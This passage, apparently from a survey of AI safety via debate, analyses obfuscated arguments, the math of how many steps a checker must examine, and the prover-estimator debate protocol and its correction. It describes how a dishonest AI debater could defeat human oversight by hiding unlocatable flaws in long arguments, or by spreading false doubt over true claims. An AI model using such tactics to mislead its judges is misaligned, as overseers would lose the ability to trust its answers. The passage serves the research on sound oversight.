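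The challenge therefore works only if the critic can create problems with planted solutions and the author cannot tell them apart from the problems that really come up in the debate. An author who can tell them apart will admit ignorance about the planted problems and keep claiming knowledge about the rest.

For some problems the critic can't plant a solution. One example uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of fixed length in a way nobody can control. The problem is to find an input that, when scrambled together with a given text, produces a fixed result, such as a string of zeros. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but finding one takes a huge number of attempts. To plant a solution, the critic would have to find a text and an input that together produce that result, which requires the same kind of search.

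A small change to the problem makes planting easy. If the required result is part of the question and can be any string, the critic can choose a text and an input, scramble them, and ask for an input that gives the same result. The result looks random to anyone who hasn't seen the input. This suggests that planting is possible when the critic can choose the required result, but the researchers couldn't turn this into a general rule.

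The researchers tried one restriction that would guarantee a supply of planted problems. The critic picks a problem and a candidate solution at random, and if the solution doesn't work, the critic reverses the question so that it does. The restriction turned out to be unreasonable because the reversed question can be much harder than the original. For example, a computer can quickly find whether a network has a route of at most a certain length between two points. The reversed question is whether there is a longer route that visits no point twice, and no fast general method for answering it is known. An honest author who could answer every question of the first kind would fail on the second.

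All of these examples are mathematical. To use the challenge against the argument about the water pipes, a critic would need similar arguments that contain known mistakes and that its author could not tell apart from the original. The post gives no method for producing such arguments.

### How strong the evidence is

In the 2021 interview, Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that dishonest debaters can make obfuscated arguments. The researchers had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that someone who practised could become good at making them. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince other people.

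The evidence is weakest for the claim that a competent critic can't find the flaw. When a reader asked whether other experts had seen the arguments and tried to find the mistakes, the answer was "Not systematically". The people who thought the flaws were hard to find were mainly those who had built the trees. A physicist who hadn't seen the trees before might have found some of the mistakes within minutes. The debate about the pipes is even weaker evidence, since the same person made the argument and failed to refute it.

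The researchers also didn't systematically count how often the tactic worked, or how often the screened judges fell for it. They thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they had excluded questions with a simple, decisive argument for the right answer. This made sense for testing debate on hard cases, but it also removed the questions an honest debater could win most easily. The experiments therefore can't show how common the problem is among questions in general.

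On the other hand, human debaters came up with the tactic under rules that the team had repeatedly revised to stop dishonest play. Barnes also said that AI systems might be able to produce obfuscated arguments even though people aren't naturally very good at it. If so, a study in which human debaters failed to produce them would not be very reassuring.

By 2025, Barnes had become less sure of the general recipe for building these arguments. Barnes wrote that it was "definitely plausible" that the recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. But Barnes did not think Brown-Cohen and Irving's new theoretical work should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice.

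Later experiments have done little to settle the question. Irving said in the same discussion that the follow-up studies lacked the statistical power to detect the problem, and that as a result too little empirical work had gone into the details. Barnes wanted experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with the debates, to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably. A study designed only to show a statistically significant improvement over a baseline needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

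*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a gain of the kind Barnes had in mind. Across experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological discoveries, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, still far below the 90% that the OpenAI group had aimed for. Overall accuracy also can't show whether the remaining errors came from flaws nobody could locate or from something more ordinary, such as a judge losing interest.

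Debate researchers take the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats it as the main way training by debate could fail to give the same results as a full examination of the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the search for ways around it as active research. Both cite the 2020 post for the problem, so their concern isn't independent evidence that it is common.

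The experiments make it plausible that obfuscated arguments can arise in ordinary language and that lay judges will struggle with them. They don't show how often this happens or how well a good expert critic would handle such arguments.

### The cost of rejecting every suspicious argument

A judge who can't tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones can still avoid ever being fooled by an obfuscated argument if they reject both kinds. The judge would reject any long argument that depends on every step being correct, unless there is good reason to think the critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

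A procedure is sound if it doesn't accept false conclusions, and complete if it accepts true conclusions that someone argues honestly. Barnes had always regarded obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, and said so in 2025 when asked what the original problem had been. The 2020 post was about how to distinguish certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, which was consistent with a judge achieving soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

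Li and colleagues build a version of this rule into their procedure for debate. The critic can either dispute a subclaim or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the author loses. In their example, a conclusion holds if a majority of 99 papers support it. If the author claims that exactly 50 do, one bad paper would overturn the conclusion, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues consider it natural to forbid such arguments when each step relies on fuzzy human judgment. But when exactly 50 papers do support the conclusion, the author loses despite being right.

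The same applies to a long proof in which every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol has a similar requirement, and Barnes noted that it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as these proofs. The protocol still discourages dishonesty when an argument doesn't meet the requirement, but it doesn't guarantee that an honest author can win.

This is a serious loss for someone who wants to use the answers. Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about a dishonest debater who could force a draw as about one who could win, because a procedure that always ends in a draw is unusable. A blanket rule against suspicious arguments makes draws easy to force, because the dishonest debater only has to cast doubt on a long argument for something true, without defending anything false.

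How much is lost depends on how many true conclusions can be supported only by fragile arguments. Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing a translation. The model might translate a sentence correctly, but its evidence would be patterns spread across an enormous amount of text, and it may have no compact argument to give a judge who speaks only one of the languages.

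In 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify. In a 2025 discussion, Barnes still found it easy to think of examples like the translation model, but said they might be relatively rare. Jacob Pfau, another participant, proposed investigating this with questions about mathematical taste. Two debaters who can see a textbook's proof would argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer another correct proof, so an honest one would have to explain why one route to the result is more natural than another. Pfau thought it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

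## How many steps a checker must examine

A judge who doesn't want to reject a long argument outright can check some of its steps. If exactly one of n steps is false and the judge checks m different steps at random, the chance of finding the false step is m/n. To have a 95% chance of finding one false step among 1,000, the judge must check 950.

Auditors and pollsters can use much smaller samples because they look for things that are common. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, 29 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. If 29 checks find no false step, that is decent evidence that fewer than a tenth of the steps are false, but almost no evidence that all of them are true.

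The formula m/n applies only if the argument contains a false step, and the chance of that has to be calculated separately. If an argument has 100 steps, each independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At least one step is therefore probably false, even though the judge can be nearly certain of each one.

### Small doubts add up

The figure of 37% depends on the steps being independent, which they often aren't. If all 100 rest on the same report and are true or false together, the chance that they all hold is 99%. If they resemble the statements in the raffle proof, where one ticket has to win, the chance is zero, even though each step is still 99% likely.

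A judge who doesn't know how the steps are connected can still limit the chance that at least one is false. That chance is at most the sum of the individual steps' chances of being false. If each step has a 1% chance of being false, the limit is 5% for five steps, but for 100 steps it is 100%, which gives the judge no assurance.

The same bound applies to conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that the doubt about a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, the doubt can equal that sum. Adams and Levine concluded in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) that someone whose premises each carry a doubt of δ can use only about 1/δ of them before the bound reaches 1 and guarantees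 nothing, unless the argument contains some redundancy. The coin argument, with 1,024 leaves and a doubt of 1/1,024 about each, is exactly at this limit.

The preface paradox involves the same arithmetic. A historian has checked every sentence of a new book and believes each one, but also knows that books of this length nearly always contain mistakes, and apologises in the preface for those that remain. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. If the book makes 2,000 statements, each 99.9% likely to be right and independent of the rest, the chance that it contains no mistake is about 14%. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) concludes that joining uncertain conclusions with "and" is unreliable, and keeps the practice only as a "lossy" rule, meaning that applying it loses some assurance.

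An apology for any remaining errors takes little away from the history book's usefulness, because most of what a reader learns from it would still be true if a few dates were wrong. The same apology would be a serious problem for a 2,000-line proof, because one wrong line can invalidate the conclusion.

The upper bound on doubt about a conclusion is lower when some premises can replace one another. Suppose a holiday requires a passport and a seat with either of two airlines. A mistake about one airline matters only if the other is also full, so the doubt about each airline needs to count only half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument of this form, with a doubt of 1/11 about the essential premise and 2/11 about each of the two interchangeable ones. Adding these doubts gives an upper bound of 5/11 for the conclusion, and halving the doubts about the interchangeable premises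 lowers it to 3/11.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The amount of checking also depends on how the subclaims combine. Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is higher when it takes fewer false subclaims to overturn the conclusion.

Suppose Alice, the author, splits a claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to all of them, and to no others, would change the conclusion. If the conclusion requires every subclaim to hold, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. In the holiday example, the passport is one sensitive block and the two airlines together are another.

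We can think of checking as a game of hide-and-seek between Alice and a critic, Bob, who may look at one subclaim. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form a sensitive block. She tries to put her errors where Bob is unlikely to look. Bob chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities that make his chance of finding an error as high as possible against the worst-case sensitive block. If both play as well as possible, Bob finds an error with probability 1/ρ.

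To work out where to look, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, and he makes the total as small as he can. With q subclaims, ρ is the smallest possible value of

t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

This is a linear program, a problem that minimizes or maximizes one sum while keeping other sums within limits. Bob then checks each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ. For the holiday, the passport needs a weight of 1 and the two airlines need a weight of 1 between them, so ρ is 2. Bob should check the passport half the time and one of the airlines the other half.

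Alice's side of the game is also a linear program, which Li and colleagues use as their definition. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of at least zero. For each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it must add up to at most 1, and the goal is to maximize the total weight. By a standard theorem about linear programs, the largest total on Alice's side equals the smallest total on Bob's.

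One common rule requires all q subclaims to hold. Each subclaim is then a sensitive block and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = q.

If Alice relies on a bare majority of 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 is also a sensitive block and needs a weight of 1. The other 49 can have a weight of zero, because Alice would lose nothing if one of them turned out to support her. This gives ρ = 50.

If Alice says that 66 papers support her, she has to be wrong about 17 of them before she loses the majority. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is therefore enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use fractions of the whole literature and get 4, because one-sixth of all the papers would have to be bad, out of the two-thirds that Alice relies on.

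| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Bad papers needed to end the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

Every row uses a majority vote as its aggregation rule, so ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. Most of the improvement comes from the first few papers beyond a bare majority.

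Fractional block sensitivity also limits how much doubt about subclaims can affect the claim they support. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if a doubt of at most δ about each subclaim never produces a doubt of more than ρ × δ about the claim above. They show that a step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. If the doubt about each paper is 1%, the doubt about whether a majority support the claim can reach 50% when 50 papers support it, but no more than 3.9% when 66 do.

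Adams and Levine had already found this factor for voting rules, also by linear programming. If each of n statements has a doubt of δ, the doubt about the conclusion that more than a of them are true can be as high as δ/(1 − a/n). In their example, a survey yields 1,000 statements of the form "this person is a Democrat", each with a doubt of 2%. The doubt about the conclusion that more than 900 of these people are Democrats can reach 20%.

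This figure is the safer one to use when one AI model has written all the subclaims, because they may well share errors. Most people would expect a much lower figure because they would assume that the errors are independent. If they were, about 20 of the 1,000 statements would be wrong, and 100 wrong ones would be practically impossible. But independence is an assumption about the world that does not follow from logic alone. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is logically valid but gives no assurance about its conclusion without that assumption.

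### A critic who samples

Li and colleagues turn this calculation into a debate. Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on the aggregation rule, the number of levels d and a limit on ρ. Alice then answers the main question.

In each round, Alice splits the claim under discussion into subclaims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't combine to give the claim she is defending, she loses at once. Bob then solves the linear program. If ρ is above the limit, he has shown that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, using the weights he computed, and the next round is about that subclaim. After d rounds, the debate reaches a leaf. The judge rules on it, and Alice wins if the ruling agrees with her answer.

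Unlike the critic in the 2018 proposal, Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't have to know which of Alice's answers is false, or even whether any of them is.

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is false. Then at least one of her answers about the subclaims is false, because correct answers would combine to give the correct conclusion. Let B be the set of subclaims she got wrong. Correcting all of them would change the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so the chance that Bob draws a subclaim from B is at least 1/ρ.

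If he does, Alice has to defend another false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies again. After d rounds, the chance that she has already lost, or has arrived at a leaf with a false answer, is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = 1/ρ^d.

One debate is a weak test when this number is small, but Bob can repeat it. If Alice's answer is false, about 3ρ^d debates give a 95% chance that she loses at least one. An honest Alice wins every time if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument stays under the limit, so Bob can reject Alice's answer after a single loss.

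That rule for rejecting an answer would be too harsh with a real judge. For ρ = 4 and three levels, 3ρ^d is about 190 debates. If the judge erred on 1% of leaves at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one debate in about 85% of such series. The organisers would have to compare how often Alice loses with how often the judge errs, which takes more debates. The formal model avoids this problem because it treats the judge's verdict on a leaf as the truth.

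The protocol's guarantee applies to each question separately. Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, covers the same class of arguments but guarantees good results only on average over many questions.

The limit on ρ is a compromise between how much work Bob must do and the range of arguments Alice may use. With a limit of 4, she needs 66 supporting papers out of 99. With 65, ρ is slightly above 4 and she loses, even though 65 is a comfortable majority. A limit of 10 would let her argue from 55 papers, but Bob would need to repeat a three-level debate about 16 times as often.

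### A tree with 970,299 leaves

A checker may need to examine far fewer steps than the tree contains. If every claim rests on 99 subclaims and the tree has three levels below the top claim, it has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The table gives ρ³ for the three cases, using the rounded value ρ = 4 for a two-thirds majority.

| What Alice claims at every level | ρ | ρ³ | Fewest false leaves that make the conclusion false |
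|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims hold, and all must | 99 | 970,299 | 1 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and most must | 50 | 125,000 | 1 |
| 66 of 99 hold, and most must | about 4 | 64 | 4,913 |

A checker can examine so few steps of the two-thirds argument because its conclusion is false only if many leaves are false (last column). A false conclusion requires at least 17 false subclaims, each of those requires at least 17 at the level below, and each of those requires at least 17 false leaves, for a total of at least 17³ = 4,913. In the other two arguments, one false leaf can be enough to make the conclusion false.

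The protocol doesn't reduce the checking required when all subclaims must hold. For the coin argument, ρ^d is 2^10, the number of leaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about ordinary recursive debate. A critic who picks at random among q subclaims at each level reaches a single hidden flaw with probability 1/q^d, so training would need about q^d debates to expose it.

Even for a stable argument, each additional level of the tree multiplies the number of steps a checker must examine by ρ. At ten levels, ρ^d is about a million for ρ = 4 and about 10^17 for ρ = 50. A million is a tiny fraction of the full tree's roughly 10^20 leaves, but it is too many questions to ask a person.

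### Why no checker can do much better

A cleverer procedure might conceivably find the flaw with far fewer checks. Li and colleagues prove that this is impossible under certain assumptions. A query in their theorem is one request for the judge's verdict on a leaf. Suppose that the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split in the tree. A checker that has an error rate of at most ε, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, then needs at least

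(1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries.

With an error rate of 5%, the checker needs at least 0.9ρ^d queries. For the tree with 970,299 leaves, that is 58 queries if ρ is 4, 112,500 if ρ is 50, and more than 873,000 if every subclaim must hold.

The proof applies the earlier hide-and-seek argument to all the leaves at once. Sensitivities multiply from one level to the next, so the whole tree, treated as one large rule about its leaves, has a sensitivity of at least ρ^d. Suppose the verdicts make the conclusion true, and consider any checker that makes at most m queries. Its chances of querying each leaf add up to at most m, so there is a sensitive block of leaves that it touches with a probability of at most m/ρ^d.

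Reversing the verdict on every leaf in that block makes the conclusion false. A checker that hasn't asked about any of those leaves sees no change and gives the same answer, so its answers in the two cases differ with probability at most m/ρ^d. A checker with an error rate of ε must accept the true conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and the false one with probability at most ε, so these two probabilities must differ by at least 1 − 2ε. Therefore, m must be at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

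The theorem allows the checker a lot of help. It treats Bob and the judge as one party. Bob is honest, both can see the entire tree, and they can question Alice as much as they like. They can also choose each query based on the previous answers.

The theorem bounds only the number of queries, so it holds however long Bob and the judge spend computing. It therefore doesn't depend on factoring, or any other problem, being hard to solve.

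### What the bound leaves open

The bound assumes that each leaf is a different question. If every leaf were about the same laboratory result, a single query would settle them all.

The other assumption is that the only way to learn the judge's verdict on a leaf is to ask for it. Computer scientists call this black-box access. The argument about RSA-2048 doesn't meet this condition, because whether an interval contains a factor can be determined by arithmetic. A critic with unlimited computing power could check every leaf without asking the judge.

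Human verdicts are harder to calculate, but they are partly predictable. A reviewer who knows that one laboratory has retracted several papers will look at its other papers first. An AI critic that has learned from many human verdicts might predict most of the rest. It could beat the bound if its predictions helped it find the false leaves, but in an obfuscated argument they probably wouldn't, because each leaf looks true on its own.

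The bound also doesn't determine how much work the human judge must do, because it counts Bob's queries too. In the million-step computation where the judge had to read only 23 bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed an all-powerful Bob who already knew which step was wrong. They also prove that the judge can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. These figures measure the work of confirming an error that someone has already found, whereas ρ^d measures the work of finding it. Li and colleagues mention an existing protocol that needs only one query even when the debaters' abilities are limited, but its running time grows with q^d, like that of a search of the entire tree.

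The time needed to check an argument depends on who answers the queries. A person who needs ten minutes for each leaf would take about 11 hours to check 64 leaves and about ten working years to check 125,000. A model that stands in for the judge could answer 125,000 queries much sooner, but its answers are useful only as far as they match what the person would have said.

A large ρ^d also counts against only the argument Alice has presented. She may have a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and this protocol gives her a strong reason to look for one.

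Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the bound. One is to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what she can compute. The other is to give up black-box access. Complexity theorists have found much stronger ways to check a computation when the checker can use the code that produces each answer. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would carry over to human judgement, because the checker would essentially have to read the code that implements that judgement. For steps that a computer carries out, the code is available, and there are encodings that make flaws easy to find.

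## Scoring probabilities instead of demanding that the flaw be found

The code reviewer knew that the program would corrupt its data but not which function was at fault, and lost because the rules required the critic to identify a false step. In prover-estimator debate, the critic only has to give probabilities. The author then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the author can't do this, and the critic wins.

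Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and a corrected version in July 2026. They call the author the prover (Alice) and the critic the estimator (Bob).

### Rounds and rewards

Alice first answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is that the answer is "yes". In the corrected version, each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
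2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He may link them, for example by saying that the second is probably false if the first is.
4. A computer draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the aggregation rule to them. The result should agree, on average, with what Bob said about the claim before.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

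Here the author, Alice, chooses the path, whereas in ordinary recursive debate the critic does. When the debate reaches a leaf, the judge rules on it using evidence from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, so Alice can't tailor the evidence to the path she took.

Let p be Bob's probability for the current claim, and let m be 1 if the drawn answers make the claim true and 0 otherwise. Let s be +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". If the claim has k levels below it, Alice receives

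ρ^(−k) × s × (m − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. At a leaf, k is 0 and m is the judge's verdict. Suppose Bob gave a claim 30%, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 80%. If Alice said "too low", she gains half the stake on average, and if she said "too high", she loses half of it.

The stake ρ^(−k) grows by a factor of ρ in every round, where ρ is the stability limit the organisers chose. Before the first round, Alice also receives a small reward equal to the probability Bob gave to her answer times ρ^(−(d+1)), where d is the number of levels.

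### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all hold. One subclaim is false, and neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob is sure that Alice's main claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false.

He also has to say that exactly one of them is false. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent, his figures would imply a 35% chance that all ten hold. That would contradict his stated probability of 0, and Alice could collect a reward by saying "too low". So Bob links his probabilities by saying that if the first nine subclaims are true, the tenth is certainly false.

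Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's 90% is too high or too low. Nine times out of ten, the subclaim is true and his figure is too low by 0.1. One time in ten, it is false and his figure is too high by 0.9. If she always says "too low", she wins 0.1 nine times and loses 0.9 once, so she gains nothing on average. The same is true if she always says "too high".

If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's 10% doubt about the subclaim becomes a 1% doubt about each of its ten parts. In general, the probability he assigns to a true subclaim is off by 1/q after one round and by 1/q² after two. The stakes rise, but that doesn't help Alice, because her average gain is still zero.

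In the coin argument with 1,024 leaves, Bob would give a leaf a 99.9% chance of being true. An honest critic could have said the same in the human experiments, but that would have given the judge no reason to side with the critic. With probability scoring, Bob doesn't need to persuade anyone that his figure is right, because Alice has to show that it is wrong.

Bob can't always spread his doubt evenly across the subclaims. If the flaws in Alice's arguments turned up in the first subclaim twice as often as in any other, she could pick that one, say his probability was "too high", and gain from it. Bob would have to learn the pattern and doubt the first subclaim more. He is safe once his probabilities account for every pattern Alice knows.

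### The theorem

The main theorem has two halves. Let V be Alice's total reward in a debate.

Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, and every margin η above zero, there is a Bob of limited size for whom

average of V over questions < (share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Completeness: suppose that for nearly every question Alice can produce a ρ-stable argument (one in which doubts grow by at most a factor of ρ per level) and answer all its subclaims correctly. Then she has a strategy that earns, on nearly every question and against any Bob, however powerful,

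average of V over the random draws ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1).

If Alice gets a fifth of the questions wrong, she can therefore earn at most four-fifths of the honest reward, plus η. If training finds the strategy that earns the most, it must answer nearly every question correctly. For example, if each condition for completeness fails on at most 1% of questions, and each debater's reward falls short of the best it could get by at most 1% of the honest reward, Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

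### Why delicate arguments lose

Completeness depends on penalizing Bob heavily for lying about a true claim. In a tree with two levels below the main claim and ρ = 4, the stakes are 1/16 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1 at the leaf. If Bob honestly gives Alice's true claim a probability of 100%, she gets only the initial reward of 1/64.

Suppose Bob gives the claim 0% instead. Alice loses the initial reward and says "too low". If Bob now gives correct probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict his 0%, and Alice gains 1/16.

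Bob can also extend the lie to the subclaims. If the claim rests on a majority vote and 66 of 99 papers support it, he can say that 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are bad. That always leaves 49, short of a majority, which agrees with his 0%, so he loses nothing in this round. But he has now given each of the 66 papers about a one-in-four chance of being bad. Alice picks one of them and says "too low" again, at four times the stake.

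If the argument depends on all 100 of its subclaims, Bob only has to say that one of them is false and that he can't tell which. He then gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. If he does the same one level down, where each subclaim has 100 subclaims of its own, the chance for each of those is 0.01%.

| Where Bob stops lying | Stake | Bob's error and Alice's gain, ρ = 4 | Bob's error and Alice's gain, 100 subclaims must all hold |
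|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1/16 | 1, gain 1/16 | 1, gain 1/16 |
| Second round | 1/4 | 1/4, gain 1/16 | 1/100, gain 1/400 |
| Leaf | 1 | 1/16, gain 1/16 | 1/10,000, gain 1/10,000 |

With the stable argument, Bob loses 1/16 by lying, wherever he stops, because the stakes grow by exactly the factor by which his error can shrink. That is four times what he would have lost by being honest. With the delicate argument, his error shrinks a hundredfold per level while the stakes grow only fourfold, so he does best by lying to the end.

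In that case he gives the same figures an honest Bob would give if the argument did contain a hidden flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, so it rejects both. The organisers could make honesty the better strategy again by setting ρ to 100, but Alice's honest reward would then be a millionth of the largest stake. Bob's margin η would have to be smaller still, and it would take a huge number of debates to notice the difference.

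Soundness does not need stability, because if Alice can't tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, she can't profit from them under any aggregation rule. So when a question has only delicate arguments, Alice still earns nothing for a wrong answer, though she may also earn nothing for the right one.

In code review, a stable argument might consist of many tests. Bob may doubt that any single test shows the program works, but the tests together still make it likely that it does. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a contrasting example in which Alice puts all the logic into "one giant Python function", which is probably full of bugs that even she can't locate. Bob can then assign low probabilities to her claims about the function, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

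Completeness also requires that Alice can answer the subclaims. In the discussion below the 2025 post, Irving explained that stability would be easy to get without this requirement. Mathematicians can rewrite a computation in an encoding so redundant that a single error spoils a large share of the entries. An argument about those entries would be very stable, but Alice might be unable to work out what the entries are.

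### A good estimator exists, but the proof can't produce one

Bob's winning strategy in the soundness half comes from a procedure that resembles training. It starts with crude probabilities and looks for a test that can distinguish them, on average, from the true answers. Each test is a short calculation that may consult Alice. The procedure adjusts the probabilities until that test can no longer tell the difference, then looks for another. The proof shows that this must stop after a limited number of adjustments, so there is a Bob of limited size whose probabilities no such test can distinguish from the true answers.

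But nobody can run the procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers to the subclaims. Finding those answers would take an infeasible amount of computation, and developers who had them wouldn't need a debate. The theorem establishes that a good estimator exists and roughly how large it has to be, but developers would have to look for it with ordinary training and might not find it.

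Bob's size is also a problem, because he has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims. In the corrected proof, his size grows with 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. For a vote among 99 papers, the standard example of a stable argument, it is about 10^89, which is far too large for the proof to be of practical use. Three lines of evidence, any two of which are enough, would have a much smaller factor, but their ρ is only 1.5.

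Bob's size also grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest reward is 1/256, and keeping η to 1% of that multiplies his size by another 650 million or so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call his effort comparable to Alice's because q stays fixed as the questions get longer. That standard is reasonable in complexity theory but a poor guide to how much compute a training run would need. These figures are upper limits, though. How large Bob has to be is an open question, and a trained model might do well at a far smaller size.

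The proof also lets Bob consult Alice, so he knows whatever she knows. A reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the setting assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could steer through arguments in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

### An average over questions

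The soundness guarantee holds only on average, so Alice can be wrong about a particular question and still do well in that debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe her reward as imperfectly correlated with being right.

For the official with one long draft law, the score of a single debate would be weak evidence of whether the draft is safe to sign. But the theorem gives a reason to expect that a system trained on many such debates will usually be right about similar questions. Prover-estimator debate is also harder to train than Li and colleagues' protocol, because Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. In their protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does.

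If Alice's average reward stays below the honest level, developers can conclude that either the training has failed or the questions don't have stable arguments that Alice can answer. A high average is less informative, because a badly trained Bob would also let Alice score well when she is wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the judge's verdict on a leaf is correct. Charlie Steiner, another reader of the post, asked what happens if people always rate claims that sound negative as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses the path, so she could lead the debate to a claim where the biased verdict contradicts Bob's estimates. Irving agreed that this was "a big issue". He sees debate as a fast way to evaluate an argument that is too long to check in full, and if people are systematically biased, even the full check could give the wrong answer. His example was using AI to do safety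 research, since people "love to be optimistic" that new safety schemes might work.

### The error in the first version

The June 2025 version, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors on the corrected version thirteen months later.

The problem was the definition of stability. The first version used conditional probabilities, which are Bob's probabilities for each subclaim given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones. An argument was stable if small errors in all of these probabilities led to an even smaller error in the conclusion. The theorem required the error to shrink by at least half at each level. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and lets the error grow by a factor of up to ρ.

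For example, suppose all 99 papers are good, and Bob falsely says there is a 10% chance that they are all bad together. His doubt about each paper is then 10%, the same as his doubt about the majority, so the error hasn't shrunk.

The first definition did not cover this lie, because it applied only to a Bob whose probability for each paper was close to the truth whatever had been drawn before. This Bob says that if the first paper is bad, the second certainly is, which is as far from the truth as possible. Under the first definition, every paper had at least a 90% chance of being good regardless of the others, so a bad majority was practically impossible and the argument looked extremely stable. Under the corrected definition, Bob may link his doubts however he likes, and a 10% doubt about each paper can add up to a doubt of almost 20% about the majority.

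### Does it solve the original problem?

In the same 2025 discussion of the paper's first version, Barnes praised the technical work but called the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". Irving agreed and described plans for experiments with people and for datasets that could reveal obfuscated arguments.

Jacob Pfau was less sure that Barnes was right to play down the result. He argued that if obfuscation only threatens completeness, most people who know about the problem should find the new work significant. He also wondered whether Barnes's real worry was that the proof only shows that a good Bob exists, which might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

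Barnes answered that the key point was different: "I don't think this protocol solves the examples given in the original post". Irving expressed agreement under the earlier comment, which did not contain this criticism, and nobody in the thread replied directly to the criticism. The closest answer is in the post itself, where Brown-Cohen and Irving say they present one route to stability but haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

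The criticism seems right. Barnes and Christiano asked for a way to tell obfuscated arguments from sound ones that are just as long and also need every step to hold. Prover-estimator debate stops a dishonest Alice from gaining from an obfuscated argument, but only by treating both kinds of argument alike.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob no longer has to find the interval that contains a factor. But the honest argument for the opposite answer is a proof, and a dishonest Bob can spread small doubts over its steps. The protocol does not use the fact that finding a mistake in such a proof is easier than finding a factor.

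Barnes had noted that the first version did not allow errors to accumulate. The correction allows them to accumulate up to the limit ρ, so a short argument with three steps that must all hold is now admissible, with ρ = 3. The long arguments that worried Barnes are still impractical. The paper kept its title, although the abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

### A first experiment

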